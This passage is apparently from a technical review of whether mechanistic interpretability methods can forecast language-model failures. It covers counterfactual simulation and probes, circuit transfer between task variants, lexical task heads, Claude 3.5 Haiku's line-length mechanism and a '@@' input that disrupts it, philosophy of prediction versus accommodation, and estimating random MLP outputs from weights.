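On the original price questions, the ordinary probe scored 0.96, ahead of counterfactual simulation at 0.91, but it fell to 0.63 when the currency symbol changed. It had probably relied on features that accompany correct answers only in the original format. Placing the same kind of probe at the causal variables instead of the last token raised the score only to 0.69, so most of counterfactual simulation's advantage in this case came from testing what the variable does.

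Confidence became less informative as the task got harder for the model. In one series of tests, the prompt began with two examples of cities from the same country. With Vietnamese cities, Llama's accuracy was 89%, and both confidence and counterfactual simulation scored 0.93. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and confidence's score fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation's score stayed at 0.93.

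MMLU was a weak case for counterfactual simulation, which scored 0.785 on the ordinary questions, compared with 0.810 for confidence. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, which have little in common except the multiple-choice format. The only variable the researchers could use was the position of the chosen option, and a model can choose an option clearly without knowing the subject. Counterfactual simulation did better than confidence, 0.810 to 0.770, when each question had a fifth option that read "The correct answer is A". Such an option may interfere with the choice itself, which the variable tracks.

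There is little evidence for larger models. On ordinary city questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.88 for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.65 for confidence. For the 70-billion-parameter model, confidence scored 0.90, and Huang and colleagues did not run counterfactual simulation because it required too much computation.

### A test on computer code

Other researchers have since tested the methods on code. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models write programs and then say, in one word, whether each program was correct. They trained predictors of whether this verdict was right on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on programs in the same language or another. The table gives the average ROC AUC.

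| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Value probing | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

For Qwen3-Coder on new languages, value probing scored an average of 0.04 higher than whichever of confidence and the ordinary probe did better on each pair of languages. This lead was small but statistically significant. For gpt-oss, neither causal method had a significant lead. No method worked reliably when Campos and colleagues moved it from one set of programming problems to another. The causal methods scored between 0.45 and 0.49 for Qwen3-Coder, slightly worse than guessing, when they were trained on competition-style problems and tested on practical ones.

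Even value probing's lead on new languages came mostly from identifying which problems the model judges badly. When Campos and colleagues compared only verdicts on programs for the same problem, all the trained methods scored about 0.62 for Qwen3-Coder. A developer could therefore use value probing to decide which problems need proper tests, but it would be much less useful for finding wrong verdicts on a single problem.

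They also found that a variable can control an answer without predicting whether the answer is right. In some later layers of gpt-oss, over 90% of swaps changed the verdict as intended, yet value probing there scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on new languages, no better than with randomly chosen directions. In two earlier layers, where only 54% to 64% of swaps worked, it scored 0.56 to 0.68. Huang and colleagues had found that some early-layer variables in Llama also had strong effects but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it then answers correctly.

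### Whether variants share a mechanism

Counterfactual simulation assumes that a model answers a variant correctly by using the same mechanism as on the original task. If the model switches to another method that also works, the score will be low and will wrongly predict failure.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested how often variants share a mechanism. They looked for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that carry out a task. To measure how much of the model's behaviour a circuit accounts for, they used its faithfulness:

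faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is how strongly the model favours the right answer over a particular wrong one. The researchers measure it with the whole model working normally, with only the circuit working normally, and with nothing working normally. If these values are 4.5, 4.1 and 0.5, the faithfulness is (4.1 − 0.5)/(4.5 − 0.5), or 0.9.

They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or kind of content. For each of three models, they found a circuit on one variant and tested it on another. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the second variant's own circuit by more than measurement noise.

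| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying who received an object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Saying what a box contains | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs (32%) transferred in both directions. In the box task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the objects. For Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, though a person would hardly consider these different tasks.

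If a circuit transfers from one task to another but not back, this suggests that one task's mechanism may include the other's or partly overlap with it. In one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for sums of two, but the circuit for two did not work for sums of three. A forecaster who studied only sums of two would have missed part of the mechanism for sums of three.

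High faithfulness doesn't prove that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box problems and looked for one circuit. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. Nearly all the connections in the mixed-task circuit came from the circuits found on each task separately, so it was mostly a combination of the two. A researcher who studies a varied dataset could mistake such a combination for one general method.

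These findings weaken the assumption behind counterfactual simulation but don't refute it. Rai and colleagues compared whole circuits, while Huang and colleagues needed only one or two variables to stay in the same place and have the same effect. Huang and colleagues' good results suggest that the variables often did so under the changes they made. A changed mechanism also doesn't necessarily cause errors, since Rai and colleagues used only tasks that the models could do reasonably well. If a circuit fails to transfer, the variant is worth testing, but the model may still get it right.

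### Weakly activated task heads

A mechanism may also be present in several variants but be weaker in some. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined why a model can do a task with one prompt and fail with another. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at giving the opposites of the same set of words varied by a factor of four depending on the prompt.

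The researchers converted the output of each attention head into the words it most resembled. For the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", the output of some heads resembled "cities", which describes the task rather than the answer. When the task was to give opposites, the output of some heads resembled words such as "opposite" and "reverse". The researchers call these lexical task heads. On average, 73% of the task heads they found for a task were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or only examples. Other heads retrieve facts about the subject, such as "Tokyo" for Japan, and the task heads influence which fact they retrieve.

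Prompts that led to wrong answers activated fewer task heads, and less strongly. Adding examples to a prompt generally increased both the number of active heads and how strongly they activated. For 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active task heads or with the strength of their output.

To test whether weak task heads cause the errors, Yang and colleagues replaced these heads' output on failed prompts with a stronger version of their average output on successful ones. This corrected some of the failures and made the retrieval heads favour the right answer more. The task heads therefore help produce the behaviour they predict, unlike some of the attention patterns that Li and colleagues used to predict which bracket rule a model would follow.

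Some prompts also activate the heads for a competing task. One prompt paired Siri with Apple and Hwasong-6, a missile, with North Korea, then asked about the Bluesmobile, the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*. The intended task was to name each product's maker, so the correct answer was Dodge. But North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country, and the model answered "America". Ambiguous examples like the missile weakened the heads for makers and strengthened the heads for countries.

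The researchers developed this account from failures they had already seen, but it implies that replacing a clear example with an ambiguous one should make errors more likely, and anyone can make that replacement deliberately. The strength of the heads is less useful for forecasting because measuring it requires running the prompt.

The evidence on combinations of tasks is limited. Yang and colleagues studied three of Khandelwal and Pavlick's two-hop tasks, such as going from a park to its country and then to that country's capital. They found separate heads for the two steps, and activating both sets recovered 12% to 50% of the model's performance. They did not show that two-hop questions usually fail because one set of heads is weak. Even on single-step tasks, the heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, so other components must matter too.

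### How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks line length

The most direct derivation of a failure from a mechanism is in Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, predicts line breaks. Models learn to do this because many online texts have lines of limited width. A model receives only tokens, so it can't see the room left on a line as a person can and has to infer how many characters each token contains.

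In the main example, each line can hold up to 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. If the next word were "tin", the line would reach only 46 characters, so the word would fit.

The model reaches this decision in several steps:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers combine the lengths of the tokens since the last line break to estimate how many characters the current line contains.
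2. Similar heads measure the earlier lines, which shows how wide a line can be.
3. Other heads compare the two lengths to estimate how many characters remain.
4. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the likely next word, and predict a line break if the word doesn't fit.

The model represents the character count as a position on a curve, mostly within six dimensions of the residual stream. In a simplified picture, one clock hand turns one degree for each character, and a second hand points to the line's maximum width. If an attention head turns the first hand forward by five degrees, the two hands line up when five characters remain. Because attention is strongest when vectors line up, the head can signal that the end of the line is near. The same rotation works for lines of any width.

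One such head can't distinguish every distance. The first one Gurnee and colleagues describe would give similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. After finding one head, they predicted that there would have to be others, and they then found several that use different rotations and together cover the whole range.

The researchers tested the explanation by changing the model's internal count without changing the text. When they replaced the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt with the count from a shorter or longer line, the probability of a line break changed accordingly. Removing the dimensions that hold the count had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

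### Inputs that mislead the count

Gurnee and colleagues then used the mechanism to design an input that should cause an error. At a line break, the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, which marks where the line began. They found that in files that list changes to computer code, some of these heads attend instead to the marker "@@", after which it can make sense to restart the count. If the heads do the same in ordinary prose, inserting "@@" should disrupt the model's measure of line length even if the actual length stays the same.

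The model gave a line break a probability of 0.79 in the original "aluminum" prompt. Inserting "@@" substantially disrupted this prediction, and the relevant heads then attended to the marker as well as the previous line break.

Any strange insertion might confuse a model, so the researchers tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most had a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely next token. A few had a much larger effect, and most of those resembled punctuation from computer code, such as ">>" and "}}". Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

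The marker also misled the model when it had to compare the lengths of two pieces of text directly, whichever option came first. If the text after "@@" was longer than the other option, the model chose the other option as the shorter one, as expected if it measured that text from the marker.

The "@@" result was a true forecast because the researchers knew what the heads did in code, inferred that a particular change to ordinary prose would cause an error, and then ran the model. The test with 180 pairs is weaker evidence of forecasting ability, because the researchers had to run each altered prompt to measure how much the heads' attention shifted. They also did not publish an advance ranking of the pairs, which could have been compared with a simple rule such as "avoid code punctuation".

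The error is better described as brittleness than as a failure of compositional generalisation. The model does have to combine three quantities (the current length, the maximum width and the length of the next word), and the altered prompt puts a familiar marker in an unfamiliar setting. But the steps needed for the right answer are the same as before, so the model doesn't have to combine skills in a new way. The error is closer to those caused by irrelevant clauses in maths problems. Nobody has yet used a mechanism understood in this much detail to predict which two-step questions a model will fail.

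Such detailed explanations also take a lot of work. Gurnee and colleagues chose to study line breaks partly because the model predicts them consistently well, which they think makes a clear mechanism more likely. A task that a model does unreliably may not have an equally clear mechanism.

Other models seem to track line length too. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) used linear probes to estimate the position in a line from the residual stream. At the best layer, the R² was 0.87 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.79 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.36 for GPT-2. Size alone didn't explain how well the models predicted line breaks. Pythia-410M predicted 64% correctly, while GPT-2 XL, which is several times larger, predicted 20%. The researchers suggest that the training data matter more. The signal peaked in later layers than in Claude, so the mechanism may differ in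 detail. The probes show only that the information is present, and the researchers did not test whether "@@" also misleads these models.

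## What makes a mechanistic explanation predictive

Gurnee and colleagues used a mechanism to predict that "@@" would disrupt Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks, whereas researchers mostly explained two-hop errors after seeing them. Either kind of explanation may fit all the known evidence, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether it should matter if an explanation came before or after the observations.

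### Prediction and accommodation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reports that, in early philosophical writing, a theory predicts a result if nobody had verified that result when the theory was constructed, and only accommodates it if somebody had. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) counts Leibniz, Peirce and Popper among predictivism's supporters.

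Maher's thought experiment involves 100 coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and adds that the last toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both predict heads for the last toss, and both match the 99 results so far, but most people would trust the second person more. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person probably has a reliable method, while the first only needed to watch the tosses.

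Other philosophers think that proposing a hypothesis before seeing the data adds nothing in itself. Keynes argued that someone who does so usually has some other reason to believe the hypothesis, and that this reason strengthens it. *Prediction and accommodation revisited* also denies that Maher found any scientifically significant way in which the order matters.

On a common alternative view, evidence known beforehand can still support a theory if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. Einstein knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit but did not use it to construct general relativity, so it could still support the theory. By the same standard, old benchmark results can test a new explanation of a language model's errors if nobody used those results to develop the explanation.

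Data can support a hypothesis that was fitted to it. If someone draws many tickets from an urn and 30% are black, the draws are good evidence that about 30% of all the tickets are black. The philosopher Colin Howson used an example like this. It has only one number to estimate, whereas a researcher looking inside a model has many components to choose from. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, and if each one had a 5% chance of appearing related to a set of errors by luck, about 51 of them would. The researcher could choose any of these and come up with a plausible explanation of its role. Testing that explanation on new errors would usually expose the mistake.

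Douglas suggests in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* that we treat an explanation as a tool for generating new predictions. A mechanistic explanation can do this only if it distinguishes the model's mechanism from others that would produce the same answers.

### Several mechanisms for the same behaviour

A model asked to add 100 to 922 and double the result could add first to get 1022 and then double that to get 2044. It could also double 922 to get 1844 and then add 200. The two methods give the same answer for every starting number, so the model's answers on this task can't show which method it uses.

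The two methods could give different answers on a new task, such as adding 100 to 922 and then tripling. A model that adds 100 first only needs to triple 1022, which gives 3066. A model that doubles first and then adds 200 has to change both steps. If it changes only the multiplication, it will triple 922 and add 200, giving 2966. Someone who knew which method the model used could therefore predict whether it was at risk of failing and what its wrong answer might be. To find out which method it uses, a researcher could look for 1022 or 1844 inside the model and test whether altering that value changes the answer.

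*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows that real transformers, too, can do almost perfectly on bracket languages with many different attention patterns, and that many of these patterns may have no clear interpretation. Good performance therefore doesn't reveal which pattern a model uses. The result concerns attention patterns, not whole circuits, and the paper leaves open whether a model with an interpretable pattern actually uses the method that the pattern suggests.

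Even a single component can have several interpretations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model trained on data where all the doctors are men and no other men appear. One of its neurons makes the model choose the masculine "el" in Spanish. The neuron could represent doctors or men, since both interpretations fit the training data. Testing the model on a sentence about a male teacher could distinguish them, because the neuron should be active only if it represents men.

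*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists several cases in which researchers explained the same phenomenon in different ways or later found that a convincing interpretation was false. It also points out that a circuit can match a model's average performance on a task but poorly match its behaviour on individual questions. Such a circuit would be unreliable for forecasting which questions the model will fail.

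### Five tests for an explanation

These problems suggest five tests for an explanation that claims to forecast failures:

- **Fixed in advance.** The forecaster chooses the layer, the threshold and every other setting before seeing results on the new task.
- **Specific.** The forecast separates inputs that will fail from inputs that will pass. Popper objected to theories that could explain any possible result, and "the model may struggle with unusual prompts" has the same fault.
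- **Better than cheap baselines.** These include the length of the input, the rarity of its words and the model's past scores.
- **Valid on new kinds of data.** The forecast still works on inputs or models unlike the ones used to develop it.
- **Cheaper than the test.** The cost of the test includes writing the questions and marking the answers, as well as running the model.

The table compares seven of the forecasts from earlier sections, including two that use no information about the model's internals.

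| Forecast | Information needed | What is forecast | Result | Baseline | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare ciphers, McCoy and colleagues | How often each shift appears on web pages | Which shifts a model can't decode | At least half right on three common shifts, under 3% on rare ones | Difficulty of the task, which suggests similar accuracy on all shifts | GPT-4 and similar commercial models |
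| Missing program pieces, Bogin and colleagues | Training programs and the correct answer | Which questions fail | ROC AUC of 0.78 to 0.92 | 0.43 to 0.55 for program length | Older fine-tuned models |
| Two-stage look-up, Wang and colleagues | A mechanism found in small models, and how each fact appeared in training | Which pairs of facts a model can't combine | Near chance when the second fact had only appeared alone | Knowing both facts, which suggests success | Small models trained for the experiment |
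| Bracket rules, Li and colleagues | Attention on ordinary strings | Which rule a model uses on unusual strings | ROC AUC of 0.85, or 0.73 for unfamiliar training settings | 0.95 and 0.54 for the training settings alone | Three-layer transformers |
| Compositional interference, Lu and colleagues | Activity on each part, and a scored sample of combinations | Which two-hop questions fail | PR-AUC of 0.70 | Failure rate of 0.60 | 14 billion parameters |
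| Counterfactual simulation, Huang and colleagues | Causal variables, and activity on the test question | Whether the model's answer is right | Best ROC AUC in 8 of 10 altered settings | The model's confidence and ordinary probes | 8 billion parameters |
| Line breaks, Gurnee and colleagues | A detailed mechanism | That "@@" will disrupt a line break | Substantial disruption | Other pairs of characters, most with a moderate effect | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

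None of these forecasts clearly passes all five tests. Among the mechanistic ones, the two-stage look-up comes closest because it identified the failing combinations in newly trained models. Those models were small and artificial, however. The line-break forecast worked on a commercial model but covered only one kind of error. Lu and colleagues made forecasts for thousands of ordinary questions, but they used answers to some of the combined questions to choose their settings. Counterfactual simulation detects errors rather than forecasting them.

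The cipher forecast challenges all of these explanations because it worked on some of the largest models of its time and required only a count of web pages. A mechanistic explanation adds something useful if it can identify failures that such a count would miss, for example by predicting which of two equally rare questions a model will get wrong.

Huang and colleagues estimate that counterfactual simulation multiplies the number of passes through the model by the number of known questions. A 10-token answer takes 10 passes to produce, so with 20 known questions the simulation takes about 200. That is a lot of extra computation if the developer already has an answer key, but it may be worthwhile if an expert would otherwise have to check the answer.

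Lu and colleagues' method can also use more computation than it saves. For 1,000 facts in 10 languages, a developer would run 1,000 English prompts and 12,000 passages of other text (1,200 per language), while running all the translated questions would take only 10,000 prompts. However, the method saves translation and marking, because the developer needs only a sample of the questions, perhaps 1,000, to choose the settings.

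### Whether predictive features must be causal

Huang and colleagues conclude that a feature can signal a model's behaviour reliably only if the model uses it. Their clearest evidence comes from training the same kind of correctness probe on different parts of the model's activity. Over the ten altered settings, the probe's ROC AUC averaged 0.78 at the causal variables, 0.71 at the last token of the prompt and 0.68 on activity outside the variables. The first two scores were nearly identical on the multiple-choice and Harry Potter tasks, and almost all of the gap between them came from the other three tasks.

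Li and colleagues used attention heads to predict which bracket rule a model would use, even though those heads often worked against that rule. Of the models with a hierarchical head on ordinary strings, 81% had only sign-matching heads, which tend to hinder the nesting rule on unusual strings, and 9% had only violation-detecting heads, which help it. A researcher who kept only the helpful heads would therefore have discarded most of the predictive signal.

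They defend this approach with instrumentalism, the view that science aims to predict what we observe and need not describe what is really there. Geneticists, for example, have linked red hair to differences in how people respond to painkillers without first showing that one causes the other. Experiments that intervene directly can also mislead. Editing a gene with CRISPR can activate a protein that suppresses tumours, so researchers may unintentionally select cells in which that protein's response is defective. Similarly, disabling part of a neural network may disturb more than the researcher intended.

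The disagreement is smaller than it appears. The sign-matching heads affect the model's answers, but in the opposite direction to what their attention patterns suggest. This is evidence against assuming that a predictive component must help, but not against looking for causes. The question-forming models are a better example of prediction without causation, because disabling their predictive heads hardly changed the results.

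A strong causal role isn't enough either, as the early-layer variables in Llama showed. If two candidate variables control the answer equally well, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that better predicts correctness.

The two studies also forecast different things. Li and colleagues compared many models, so a side effect of learning the nesting rule could be as informative as the mechanism itself if the two usually developed together. Huang and colleagues judged different answers from the same model. Changing the wording can break the link between a side effect and a correct answer, but a variable that the answer depends on should stay informative as long as the model keeps using the same method.

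Researchers could test this account by measuring a causal variable and a side effect in the same set of models. If the account is right, the causal variable should predict better when the inputs change, but the two should predict about equally well when only the random seed changes. Causal variables may be more practical for a developer with only one large model, even if both approaches are sound.

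### What researchers require of an explanation

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal. They recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. But they accept that a correlation may sometimes be good enough if it also holds on the test data, which would allow forecasts like those of Li and colleagues. They also complain that researchers rarely compare interpretability methods fairly with simpler ones on real tasks.

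*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets stricter requirements. A mechanistic explanation must be open to refutation, refer to things that exist in the model, and trace an unbroken causal chain from input to output. The paper distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. Both ways of adding 100 and doubling would be behaviourally faithful, but only the one the model uses would be explanatorily faithful. On this view, a feature that merely accompanies a rule may be a useful rule of thumb, but it doesn't explain how the model works.

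Their standard doesn't guarantee good forecasts, though, because it applies to a particular set of data. An explanation could match every step the model takes on ordinary inputs and still be wrong about unusual ones, where the model may work differently.

Lee and colleagues address this problem by requiring explanations to be predictive, falsifiable and reproducible. They rated four common families of methods, using their overall judgement rather than experimental scores, and concluded that none meets all three requirements. Probing came closest, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. Attention patterns failed on all three, although the bracket experiments show that they can be predictive in at least some small models.

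A forecaster who argues from geometry has to commit to a specific measure. Researchers could measure the angles between concepts, the number of dimensions a concept occupies, or the distance between groups of vectors, and each may imply different failures. Lu and colleagues committed to one measure when they defined compositional interference, so their forecasts could turn out to be wrong.

### Estimating average behaviour from the weights

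All the mechanistic forecasts in the table require running a model on at least some inputs. The strictest standard would be to calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights alone. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center did this for a simple kind of network (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*).

Each layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to each total, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. MLPs have no attention heads. Wu and colleagues gave their MLPs random weights and tried to estimate the average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

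For a single unit, the calculation is short. Suppose it has two independent inputs, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their weights are 3 and 4. The total then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the average output after ReLU is

5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99

Someone who estimated this by sampling would need about 21,000 random inputs to bring the typical error down to 1%.

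Later layers are harder because their inputs are related to each other and no longer follow a normal distribution exactly. Wu and colleagues describe these inputs with cumulants, a series of numbers that starts with the means, followed by the variances and covariances. Higher cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The method works as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the network's inputs, which are known exactly.
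2. Calculate how the first set of weights changes them.
3. Estimate how the function applied to each total changes them, using a series of polynomials.
4. Repeat for every layer, then take the mean of the final output.

Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks but takes more computation. For a network with n units per layer and a target mean squared error of ε², the computing time grows as

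sampling: n² / ε²  best new method: n / ε²

The new method is therefore faster by a factor that grows with the network's width. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial functions, and a target error that is small enough for the network's width.

The experiments used ReLU networks with 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four, the error was roughly 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, they did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. The comparison counts only arithmetic operations, but the current code also spends a lot of time on other steps.

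The method was particularly good at estimating the probability of rare events, which matters for failures that an ordinary test would miss. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. Their typical error was under 30% even for events as rare as about 1 in 570,000, which 5,695 samples would almost never include.

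Trained networks are the main open problem, because training gives the weights a structure that random weights lack. Wu and colleagues expect a method for trained networks to need information about how training produced the weights. They conjecture that, with this information, a calculation of this kind could match any other way of estimating a network's average behaviour. It might even estimate how often one chess program would beat another without playing a game. Sharkey and colleagues describe work that took a different approach and, with great difficulty, proved limits on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer trained on an artificial task.

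Nobody can describe ordinary text with a simple formula like the normal distribution, which further complicates predictions about language models. Artificial tasks may be easier because a researcher can specify exactly which numbers or commands the inputs contain. But an average over all the inputs wouldn't identify which ones the model fails on. To predict that a model will fail at adding 100 and then tripling, a researcher would have to repeat the calculation for that combination alone.
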